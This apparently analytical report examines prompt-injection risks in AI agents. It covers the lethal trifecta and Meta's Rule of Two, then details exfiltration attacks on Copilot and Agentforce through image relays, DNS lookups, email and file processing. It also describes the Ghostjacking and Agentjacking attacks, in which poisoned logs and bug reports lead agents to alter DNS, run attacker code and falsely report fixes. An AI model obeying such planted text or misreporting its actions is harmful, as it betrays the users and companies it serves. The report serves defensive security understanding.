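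A single connector can supply all three. Willison's example is the official MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. It could read public issues that anyone could file, open private repositories, and publish their contents in proposed code changes. More often the parts come from different connectors. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) examines a failure reported by Snyk, a security vendor, in which one MCP server fetched web pages and another converted files to plain text. A hostile page could make the agent read a local file through the second server and send it out through the first. Each call was valid on its own, and the user had asked only for a summary of the page.

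Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported such flaws since April 2023. He writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. He adds that vendors can't do this for customers who combine tools themselves, as MCP encourages them to do.

The trifecta does not cover attacks that cause damage without stealing data. Suppose an agent reads public tickets and can restart production servers, but has no access to private data and no way to send anything out. An instruction planted in a ticket could still take the company's website offline. Blue41's *Beyond the lethal trifecta* argues that the trifecta suited agents that mainly retrieved data but omits agents that act. Blue41 sells security for AI agents, but Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, also accepts that his model covers only data theft and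 that prompt injection can cause "even nastier" harm. The day before he published the trifecta, Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, had discussed a Google paper that treats rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data as separate risks.

Another disagreement concerns whether a company has to remove one of the three. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they couldn't rely on their iron. Willison replied that this is the wrong approach to security, since an attacker will look for the 1% of cases that get through. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

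Anthropic has since claimed that its models can handle all three capabilities together. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the "auto mode" of its coding agent, in which software decides whether an action should be stopped. None of 720 attack attempts, based on 72 scenarios, succeeded against its newest models. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such mode could recognise a malicious software package presented as a normal step in setting up a project. The result is impressive for coding agents, but it doesn't show how an agent would fare in a mailbox or ticket queue against attackers who can keep adjusting their text.

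### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a rule that also covers damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assigns letters to three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session, which lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context. If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta presents the rule as a temporary measure until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

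Meta applies it to an email assistant that receives a spam message designed to turn the assistant against its owner. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove B by running the assistant in a test environment without sensitive data. The developer can also limit C by letting the assistant send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

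The rule counts more agents as dangerous than the trifecta does, because B includes systems as well as data and C includes changes as well as messages. Applied to four simple agents, the two models give these results:

| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads customers' mail, searches customer records, sends replies | All three parts present | All three properties; needs supervision |
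| Reads public tickets, restarts production servers, has no private data or outward channel | Only untrusted content | All three properties; needs supervision |
| Reads web pages and changes files in an isolated test environment | At most two parts | A and C; allowed |
| Reads internally generated payroll figures and emails them to an outside accountant | No untrusted content | B and C; allowed |

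Meta also permits an agent to change configuration during a session. It could browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses the ability to communicate. The order matters because hostile text may already be in the context when the private data arrives. A developer who follows this advice should also disable state-changing actions before granting internal access, since the hostile text could otherwise cause the agent to alter internal systems.

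For a coding agent that works across internal infrastructure, Meta suggests removing A (untrusted input) through "author-lineage", or filtering the agent's data by who wrote it. Like the similar authorship test, this filter handles copied text poorly. An employee's ticket that quotes a customer would probably pass.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He argued that this pair can do harm even when the agent has no access to private systems or sensitive data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

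Ayzenberg's reply works, but it complicates the rule. An agent that can change something important has access to a sensitive system by definition, so it has both B and C. For sabotage, the three properties therefore reduce to two: untrusted input and the power to make a consequential change. ai-era's *Lethal Bifecta*, which contains notes on a March 2026 talk by Andrew Bullen of the payments company Stripe, treats this pair as a separate problem with its own remedy. A company that has dealt with leaks or sabotage may still be exposed to the other, because limits on outgoing traffic don't stop an agent from destroying records in the company's own database, and reviewing the agent's actions doesn't catch a quiet leak.

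A second objection, raised by the vendor Evoke Security (2025), is that the rule often shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta itself warns that users may approve an action blindly. In a study that Anthropic published to support its auto mode, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command inserted into their session. An approval prompt that people nearly always accept can satisfy the wording of the rule without giving much protection. Meta hopes that automated overseers will eventually do some of this checking, and concedes that background agents are hard to fit into the rule.

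The session limit is a further weakness, because text can outlast a session. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested seven agent configurations with malicious skills that left material in saved files for a later session to use. The attacks succeeded in 64.7% of cases overall, with rates from 46.7% to 77.4% across configurations. The attacker controlled several skills, which someone sending an email usually can't do, but the results still show that starting with a fresh context doesn't remove malicious material from an agent's saved files.

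mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a short commentary, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own memory. The rule would be stronger if it did, because a note saved from a hostile web page remains untrusted under the authorship test. The next session then has property A from the start, even if the agent opens nothing from outside.

### Counting leak paths

A company can use the trifecta to compare designs by counting the leak paths in each. A leak path needs one untrusted source, one private store and one outward channel. For example, a service-desk agent might read three untrusted sources (incoming email, tickets from a public form and web pages) and search two private stores (customer records and an archive of past incidents). It might also have two outward channels, because it can email people outside the company and its answers can display images from the web. This design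 has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 leak paths.

Blocking outside images leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 paths. Also limiting email to colleagues leaves 3 × 2 × 0 = 0. Removing every source or both stores would also leave zero paths, but the agent would then have no input to answer or no stored data to use in its answers. Willison says outward channels are generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove, and Stripe, according to ai-era, considers them the only feasible part to remove.

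Partial fixes can leave an agent exposed. OpenAI notes that requiring approval before an agent sends a message doesn't prevent disclosure through another permitted path. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a rough comparison, using a benchmark of 400 attack tools that all succeeded when nothing blocked them. Blocking every listed dangerous combination of actions reduced success to 15%, while blocking only some of them left it at 80%. The remaining 15% came from two types of tool that sent data out but that the benchmark had classified as ordinary writes. These results came from applying fixed rules to a list of tools, so they show what the rules cover and don't estimate how often a live agent would leak data.

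The service-desk example contains the same kind of mistake. Opening a web page, like running a web search, sends out whatever the agent put in the request, so browsing is an outward channel as well as a source. With three channels, the agent starts with 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths. Six remain after the company closes the two channels it knew about, so a count of zero is reliable only if the list of channels is complete.

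The count also gives every path the same weight, although an archive of printer faults matters less than customer records, and a stranger can send an email more easily than change a page the agent visits. The paths also do not fail independently. One model reads all three sources, so a style of text that deceives it in an email may also deceive it in a ticket. Cutting the paths from twelve to six may barely reduce the risk if an attacker can use any of the six that remain.

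This count omits sabotage, as well as chains in which a second agent acts on text that the first one saved. If the agent has four state-changing actions, such as closing incidents and unlocking accounts, each of the three untrusted sources could trigger each action, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 sabotage paths. These paths remain even if the company closes the outward channels.

Finally, planted text can affect a decision without giving an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation, and notes that it can work even when the agent doesn't mistake data for a command. A customer could falsely write that a fault has stopped work at a hospital, and the service-desk agent might move the ticket ahead of a real emergency. The agent has to read such claims to do its job, and closing an outward channel doesn't stop false ones from affecting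 its decisions.

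## Reading private data and sending it out

A company can only close the outgoing channels it knows about. In 2025 and 2026, researchers got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce through images, name lookups and the background processing of files, which few administrators would have thought of as ways to send data. Microsoft and Salesforce fixed most of these flaws within months, but researchers, sometimes the same ones, then found new routes.

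All the attacks named in this section are demonstrations by companies that sell security products. These companies benefit when a flaw sounds severe, but they also had to show the flaw to the affected product's vendor, and in nearly every case the vendor changed the product.

### How a leak works

Suppose a finance director uses an assistant that can search her mailbox and files. An attacker sends her an email about the annual budget, with instructions for the assistant further down. She never opens the email, but the assistant can still find it in her mailbox.

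Two days later she asks the assistant which budget questions are still open. The assistant can't read the whole mailbox for every request, so search software picks the passages that best match her question and adds them to the model's context. The attacker's email is about the budget, so the software picks it too.

An attacker who plants text in an email has to guess what the recipient will ask the agent about, but any later request could still retrieve the email. If each request had an independent 2% chance of retrieving it, the probability that at least one of 100 requests would do so would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real requests are not independent, because people keep asking about the same subjects. That helps an attacker who knows the victim's job and hurts one who guesses wrong. Planting text in a customer record takes less guesswork, because someone at the company has to deal with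 each new enquiry.

Once the instructions are in the context, the model may follow them and search for something private, such as planned redundancy payments. The file store checks the director's permissions and returns the figures, just as it would if she had asked for them herself. The model may not need to search, because her request may already have brought private material into the context. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data that the text's author could not have opened.

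Finally, the assistant writes the budget summary the director wanted and adds an image whose web address contains the redundancy figures. When her browser requests the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server, which records it. She sees a useful answer, perhaps with a small broken image at the end. Researchers call this kind of attack zero-click because she did nothing except use the assistant as usual.

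An approval step on outgoing email would not have stopped this. A log of tool calls would show only that the assistant searched the director's files on her behalf, as it is meant to do.

### The outward channels

Most of these channels work because a computer sends a request to an address, and whoever controls that address can record the request. The agent only has to get private data into the request. The channels differ in which computer sends it and whether a person has to act first.

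An agent can send data out by putting it in the address of a link in its answer, but the data leaves only when the user clicks the link. The link's visible text can be anything, including the title of a plausible source, so the user may never look at the address. People also have good reason to click sources that their own company's assistant gives them.

The browser requests an image as soon as it displays the answer, without a click from the user. Vendors try to control this with a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load material. The policy blocks direct requests to the attacker's server, but a site on the list can act as a relay if it runs a service that fetches other addresses on request. The browser contacts the approved site, and the approved site contacts the attacker's server. Making a server fetch an address that an outsider chooses is called server-side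 request forgery. Large technology companies run many services that fetch addresses, such as search engines and link checkers, so a policy that approves a company's own domains may approve several relays.

Chat previews can also leak data without a click. When someone posts a link in Slack or Microsoft Teams, the chat software often fetches the page to show its title and a picture under the message. If an agent posts a link with the data in its address, that fetch can send the data out before any colleague reads the message. The request usually comes from the chat provider's servers, so the customer's firewall cannot block it.

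DNS lookups happen even earlier, because a computer has to ask the domain name system for a website's network address before it can contact the site. Other servers pass the request along until it reaches one that answers for that domain. The domain's owner can therefore see which names people look up under it, and one of those names could contain stolen data. A rule that blocks only the connection doesn't prevent this, because the lookup has already happened. A full domain name can have at most 253 characters, which is too short for a contract but long enough for a password or the value of a deal.

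An attacker needs no such trick if the agent can send email, as an agent that answers customers can. A planted instruction can supply both the recipient and the text, and an email can hold far more data than a web address. Checks for forged senders will pass the message because it comes from a genuine company account.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak and published the details that June, after Microsoft had fixed it. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) describes an email written with Markdown, a simple notation that chat software turns into links and images.

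The attack worked the same way as in the finance director's case. The victim asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email, and the data went out in an image URL. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could take anything in Copilot's context without relying on any specific user behaviour.

Microsoft already filtered incoming text for injected instructions, removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and used a content security policy to limit where the browser could load images from. Aim Labs got past all three safeguards. It bypassed the content security policy by using a Microsoft service that the policy allowed as a relay. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that it had affected none of them.

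Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks he had already listed in other products. It was new mainly because it defeated so many safeguards in one product and didn't require the user to click anything.

### SearchLeak and ChatMate

A year later, Varonis, which sells data security software, published SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The attack started with a link instead of an email. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so checking the domain before clicking would not have helped. Clicking the link opened Copilot's enterprise search with the attacker's prompt already entered. Copilot then searched the victim's mail, calendar and files with the victim's permissions.

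A timing fault let the data out through an image request. Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still generating it. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the browser briefly treated an image in the unfinished answer as real and requested it before the safeguard that should have made it harmless took effect. The request went to Bing's image search, which the content security policy allowed, and Bing fetched the address from the attacker's server.

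*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists sign-in confirmation codes among the data at risk, along with emails and meeting details. These codes are only a few digits long, so even a channel that carries very little data can leak them. An attacker who already has someone's password could use one to sign in to the account, if the code reaches them before it expires.

In August 2026, a researcher at Rubrik, a data security and backup company, demonstrated a malicious document that opened a two-way channel into the victim's chat with Copilot (Lahav, 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*). The attacker could send a prompt, read the answer and then decide what to ask next. In the attacks above, the attacker has to decide what to ask for when writing the planted text. A two-way channel would be much more useful to a thief who doesn't know what a company stores, because each answer can show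 where to look next.

### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak, now Cato AI Labs at Cato Networks, another security vendor, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot on December 3, 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a return to the same product a year after EchoLeak. Each attack starts with an email that the victim doesn't have to open and depends on Copilot retrieving that email while handling a normal request.

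The fullest press account, Antipov's Russian-language *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026), reports that Microsoft had changed Copilot's defences since EchoLeak, but that Copilot could still treat instructions from an untrusted source as part of its task. Copilot had also gained new abilities, including creating files and running code, which gave the researchers more ways to get data out.

In one attack chain (CVE-2026-124115), Copilot put confidential data into an image's address, the victim's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the data to an outside server. SearchLeak had used a similar relay through Bing but required a click.

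Another chain (CVE-2026-124132) used Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Microsoft's servers then process each new file in the background. In Cato's tests, this processing sent confidential data out between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended. The employee didn't have to open the file, and closing the chat immediately would not have prevented the leak.

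The remaining chain (CVE-2026-78501) used Copilot's code interpreter, an isolated environment where Copilot runs programs it has written. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic can enter or leave such environments. The researchers broke the isolation and sent data out directly. Agents that customers build in Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, although Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw affected those agents.

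Microsoft has patched all three chains. It received Cato's reports between July 29 and August 20, 2026, and released fixes on September 17, November 11 and November 15. Antipov lists these dates but doesn't match them to particular chains. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) gives the same period. These dates mean each repair took between 28 and 109 days.

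Cato's researchers directed AI agents that helped them find the flaws. The agents wrote test scenarios, studied the cases in which Copilot refused, and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers could do the same, and a defence that stops the first hundred attempts would then give less protection than it did when a person had to write each one.

### Salesforce Agentforce: ForcedLeak

The attacks on Agentforce began with a public web form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns each form submission into a lead, a record of a potential customer.

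Noma Security used this feature for ForcedLeak, which it reported to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. According to The Hacker News, the attacker put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent did so, but it also searched the customer database for other leads and put what it found in the address of an image.

Salesforce's list of approved domains should have stopped the image from loading. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for about $5. Salesforce's software then treated Noma's server as trusted because the domain was still on the list.

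*Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) relays Noma's account that Salesforce started investigating as soon as it heard of the flaw. Salesforce recovered the domain and released patches that stop Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside the customer's trusted list. Noma announced its findings on September 25, 2025.

A month before that announcement, Salesforce had also changed which actions need a person's confirmation. An August 25, 2025, entry in its *Security Advisories* cites prompt injection as the reason. The affected actions include creating a support case, commenting on one and cancelling an order. Such changes matter for agents that can write to outsiders, because a list of trusted web addresses has no effect on email.

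### PipeLeak and ShareLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published two attacks that sent data out by email. In PipeLeak, text in a public lead form got an Agentforce agent to look up other leads and email them to an outside address. In ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520), text planted through a SharePoint form got an agent built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio to send customer data out through Outlook.

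Both agents used mail functions that their owners had given them. Either attack could send the data out in the body of an ordinary message, without needing an expired domain or a relay.

Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a flaw in its own product, gave it a catalogue number and patched it before Capsule published. Salesforce replied that PipeLeak depended on how the customer had configured the agent.

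Salesforce has a point in calling this a matter of configuration. The danger comes from connecting an agent to a public form, letting it read every lead and allowing it to email anyone without approval, and a customer could avoid that combination using the same software. But by default, a newly defined action doesn't require confirmation, so an administrator could build the vulnerable version without changing any security setting. Treating the problem as one of configuration leaves each customer to discover it as well as fix it.

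### SalesBleed

Zenity, another vendor of security for AI agents, revisited the web form in 2026. In SalesBleed, as in ForcedLeak, a stranger's instructions sat in a lead until an employee asked the agent to work on it. Antipov (2026) emphasises this delay in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*. The attacker never had to sign in to Salesforce or contact the employee.

By this time Salesforce was removing untrusted web addresses from the agent's answers. Zenity bypassed this and extracted data through DNS lookups, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but Zenity noted that it could have instructed the agent to retrieve anything the agent's record-query tool could reach, which in a typical set-up includes accounts and contacts.

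Zenity also reported that the agent sent a reply in Slack, Salesforce's chat service, without anyone's approval. A reply can do harm even without stolen data, because colleagues tend to trust messages from the company's own agent. If the reply includes a link, Slack may also fetch a preview.

Zenity told Salesforce about the flaws in June 2026 and published them on September 24. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the address-removal bypass was fully fixed on August 18, and this fix alone was enough to stop the attack. Reports of the fix date differ by a day.

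### The cases compared

The table follows the order of publication and gives each ReLeak chain its own row.

| Case | Who could plant text | What the agent could read | Channel | What the user had to do | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Anyone who could email the user | Data in Copilot's context | Image, relayed by a Microsoft service | Ask an ordinary question | A change on Microsoft's servers |
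| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Anyone who found the web form | Leads in the customer database | Image on an expired approved domain | Ask the agent to process the lead | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced its list of trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Anyone who found the web form | Other leads | Email | Nothing beyond normal use | Salesforce attributed the problem to configuration |
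| ShareLeak, April 2026 | Anyone who could fill in the form | Customer data in SharePoint | Email | Nothing beyond normal use | A patch to Copilot Studio |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Anyone who could send the user a link | The user's mail, calendar and files | Image, relayed by Bing | Click the link once | A change on Microsoft's servers |
| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Anyone who found the web form | Accounts, contacts and other customer data | DNS lookup | Ask the agent to process the lead | Salesforce closed the bypass of its address removal |
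| ReLeak (image), December 2026 | Anyone who could email the user | Whatever the user could open | Image, relayed by Bing | Ask an ordinary question | Patched by November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak (document), December 2026 | Anyone who could email the user | Whatever the user could open | Background processing of a saved file | Ask an ordinary question | Patched by November 15, 2026 |
| ReLeak (code), December 2026 | Anyone who could email the user | Whatever the user could open | Direct connection from the code interpreter | Ask an ordinary question | Patched by November 15, 2026 |

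Severity scores are a poor way to rank these cases because different organisations assign them and disagree about the inputs. The scores use a common scheme called CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. ForcedLeak has the highest score here, at 9.4, up from an initial 9.1 according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The ReLeak code chain's score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review.

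Severity ratings for SearchLeak differed partly over whether the victim has to act. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 6.5, partly because the victim has to click a link. The US National Vulnerability Database assumed no user action was needed and scored it 7.5, while Varonis called it critical. Microsoft's reading fits the published attack better, since that attack did require a click. Still, an attacker who sends the link to a thousand employees needs only one of them to click it.

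### Did the fixes reach the cause?

Critics argue that vendors closed one channel after another without fixing the cause, which is that the model still follows instructions in text it should only read. In 2025, Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and predicted that more such flaws would follow. His employer sold protection against them, but his prediction proved correct over the next fifteen months.

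The evidence is clearest for Salesforce. After ForcedLeak, the company described its list of trusted addresses as a control that prevents data from escaping "after a successful prompt injection", which means it expected some injections to succeed. A year later, a stranger could still plant instructions through the same kind of form, and the agent could still follow them. Salesforce's fix for SalesBleed also concerned web addresses. As reported, neither fix limited what the agent could read while processing a single lead. If the agent could have opened only that lead, an attacker could have stolen little.

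For Microsoft, the argument rests more on how the flaws recurred. An outside email could steer Copilot in January 2025, and another could in the summer of 2026. SearchLeak used Bing as a relay, and ReLeak later did too, so Microsoft may not have fully closed even that channel the first time. Microsoft also places the fault at the output end in its entry for another Copilot flaw, which Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces. The entry describes a failure to make special characters harmless before passing Copilot's output to other software.

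But Microsoft did more than close channels. It had a filter for injected instructions before EchoLeak, and Antipov reports that it changed Copilot's defences afterwards. Cato's automated systems spent part of their time analysing Copilot's refusals, so some of the attempts must have failed. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks, so these cases don't show whether Copilot had become harder to deceive, or by how much.

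"The cause" is also ambiguous. If it means that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data, neither vendor could have removed it, because nobody knows how to. Closing channels is then a reasonable response and often the quickest. It also has lasting value when the fix is general. Refusing every address outside a list stops all attacks that need an unlisted address, provided the software recognises addresses correctly, whereas buying back an expired domain stops only one attack.

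The criticism applies least to the code interpreter. A sandbox that is supposed to block all network traffic but lets some out has a conventional security flaw, which engineers can find and fix without solving prompt injection. The timing fault in SearchLeak is the same kind of flaw. But vendors keep adding features, and each one that creates a file or contacts a server may open another channel.

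On balance, the claim is right about Salesforce's repairs for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed. It is probably right about much of Microsoft's work too, though more is publicly known about when Microsoft fixed these flaws than about what it changed. The vendors could have done more to limit their agents' reach, which doesn't depend on any advance in research, but it would be unfair to conclude that they ignored the underlying problem.

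### Whether anyone has used these attacks

No public report describes a real attack through any of the flaws in the table. Cato knew of no exploitation or affected customers when it published ReLeak. Microsoft made a similar statement about EchoLeak, and researchers made the Salesforce cases public as demonstrations.

Criminals may have had easier ways to steal data than manipulating an AI model. In August 2025, Salesforce cut off Drift, a chat product from Salesloft, after attackers stole the access tokens that connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers used the tokens to export data in bulk.

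The absence of reports is also weaker evidence here than for many other kinds of attack, because these leaks leave few traces. The victim sees a normal answer, the agent reads files that the user is allowed to read, and when Bing relays the data, the victim's browser contacts only Microsoft. Someone else could also have bought the expired domain before Noma did. The Hacker News passed on advice to search existing leads for unusual instructions, which would at least reveal planted text that nobody had deleted.

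Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), an article on a Brazilian forensics site, lists three things an investigator would have to connect to reconstruct a leak from Copilot: the outside email, the employee's legitimate request and the outgoing request that carried the data. A customer can find the first two in its own mail and Copilot records. In the document chain, Microsoft's servers made the outgoing request up to eight minutes after the chat ended, so it would not appear in the customer's network logs.

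## Changing cloud settings and running code

Unlike an agent that can only read and send information, an agent that can change a company's systems can do serious damage without access to private data. For example, it can point the company's web address at an attacker's server, and keeping confidential files away from it doesn't prevent this. Meta's Rule of Two covers such agents, but the lethal trifecta does not.

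A changed setting can also let an attacker do things that a stolen document wouldn't. For example, an attacker with a new administrator account can read files, create more accounts and switch off logging without using the agent again.

These changes are hard to tell from ordinary work. Administrators edit DNS entries and grant roles every day, and an agent that uses an administrator's credentials leaves the same log entry as the administrator would. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), calls the result "attribution collapse". A company that can't show whether a person or an agent made a change may lack the evidence to tell its regulator how serious the incident was.

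### Ghostjacking and the firewall log

Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated an attack of this kind at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on August 9, 2026. It calls the technique Ghostjacking and showed it working through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. In the Cloudflare version, the victim's firewall delivers the attacker's text.

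Cloudflare's firewall copies parts of each blocked request into its log word for word, including the field where the visitor's software normally identifies itself. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, an attacker fills this field with text that resembles a security scanner's output, then sends a request that the firewall will block.

Later, an employee asks an agent to review the blocked requests. The agent mistakes the planted text for a finding about the company's DNS and tries to fix the problem by changing the entries to point to the attacker. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* adds that the agent then reports to the employee that the issue is resolved.

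The agent in the demonstration was Cursor, a coding tool with two MCP connections to Cloudflare. One let it read log data, and the other gave it write access to Cloudflare's API. The agent changed the DNS record that holds the website's IP address and added a record that makes one domain name an alias for another. SC Media reports that these changes allow an attacker to reroute web traffic and email. The attacker did not need a Cloudflare account at the victim company.

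Tenet also tested the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, and reports that it worked nine times out of ten. Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, notes that this was on Cloudflare's recommended set-up. SecurityWeek describes the recommended part as the firewall configuration that blocks and logs the request. A company can follow that recommendation without giving a log-reading agent write access to DNS.

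The press accounts don't give the number of runs, how many wordings Tenet tried beforehand, or whether the agent had to pause for approval. With exactly ten runs, the usual 95% confidence interval would stretch from about 55% to almost 100%. The approval step matters most, because a person asked to confirm a change to the company's main DNS entry might have refused. But an apparent scanner finding is the sort of reason that would persuade a busy administrator to agree. The figure is good evidence that the attack can work reliably against one model in one configuration, but we can't infer much from it about how often the attack would work elsewhere.

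Tenet used a second AI session to write the attack. Each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept, and the attacking session adjusted the text. This was a laboratory test with memory switched off in both sessions. Like Cato's work on Copilot, it suggests that attackers can automate much of the trial and error.

### What control of DNS opens

A small edit to a domain's DNS entries can do more than redirect visitors and mail, because other organisations treat control of those entries as proof of who owns the domain. The accounts of Ghostjacking describe nothing beyond the rerouted traffic. The further steps an attacker could take are inferred from how certificates, email and password resets normally work.

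Someone who can edit a domain's DNS can redirect the website's visitors to a false site and obtain a genuine certificate for it, often within minutes. Browsers show a warning when a site has no valid certificate for its name, so with this certificate the false site produces none. The authorities that issue certificates usually check only that the applicant controls the domain. They ask the applicant to publish a particular value, either in the domain's DNS or on the website to which the DNS points, and someone who can edit the DNS can do either. The false site can then collect visitors' passwords and the cookies that keep them signed in, which their browsers send automatically.

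A company can use another DNS entry to name the only authorities allowed to issue its certificates. This helps against many kinds of fraud, but an attacker who can edit all of the domain's DNS entries can change that one too.

DNS records also specify which servers receive a domain's email. If an attacker changes these records, messages from outside the company go to the attacker's server, which can copy them and forward them to the company so that staff notice little. The change doesn't expose older messages, and it usually doesn't expose mail between colleagues, which stays inside the company's own mail system.

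An attacker who can read only new mail can still use it to reset passwords. Many online services let anyone who knows an email address request a reset link, which they send to that address. The attacker can request links for employees' accounts with a payroll provider or code host, then find them in the incoming mail. A second sign-in factor, such as an authenticator app, can keep the attacker out of an account unless the service also lets people reset that factor by email.

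One of those accounts may be with the registrar, the firm where the company registered its domain. An attacker who takes over that account can lock the owner out, and correcting the DNS entry then no longer ends the attack. Even after a prompt correction, any certificate the attacker obtained remains valid until it expires or the authority revokes it, and the attacker stays logged in to any account they have entered until someone closes the session. Public logs record nearly all new certificates, so a company that monitors them for its own name has a fair chance of noticing one issued to an attacker.

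### Running code from a fake error report

Ghostjacking extended Agentjacking, which Tenet had published two months earlier, on June 9, 2026. Agentjacking used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. A website must be able to send these reports from any visitor's browser, so the key for submitting them is in the page's code, where anyone can copy it. The key can't be used to read anything, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. When only people were reading the reports, a false one mostly wasted a developer's time.

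Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes how an outsider uses the public key to file a fake error whose text imitates the layout of Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the recommended command, which downloads and starts the attacker's program.

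The agent had the developer's full privileges on their own machine. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) lists AWS keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories among the things the agent could reach. As in Goel's container scenario, these credentials and addresses were on the machine for other work.

Tenet Security reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and says more than 100 agents acted on an injected error. It calls the tests controlled, but also reports confirmed execution at outside organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* found it unclear whether criminals had used the method.

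Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with a usable public key. Only 71 of these, about 3%, had a site among the million most popular, according to *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026). A usable public key lets an outsider file a false report, but the organisation may not have an agent that will read it.

Telling the agents to ignore untrusted data didn't stop them from running the code. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that this happens because the agent treats the fix as the result of its own investigation, so a warning about outside data never seems to apply. This explanation fits what Tenet saw, but the reported tests don't isolate it as the cause.

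The Datadog version of Ghostjacking works much the same way. Datadog collects logs and performance data, and it too has a key meant for public web pages. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys. An outsider can use one to plant a false diagnostic alert, which enters an agent's context when an engineer asks the agent to check for errors. In Tenet's demonstration, Claude Code ran the attacker's program, which sent cloud credentials and other secrets off the machine.

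Outside text can start a program without the model choosing to run a command. Microsoft (2026) described such a flaw in AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for prototyping agents. A web page opened by a browsing agent could reach an MCP connection on the same machine and start programs there. Datadog analysed a publicly released malicious skill for Claude Code. While preparing the skill for the model, Claude Code ran a command that sent a GitHub token to the attacker. In Datadog's controlled test, the model refused to use the skill, but only after the token had been sent.

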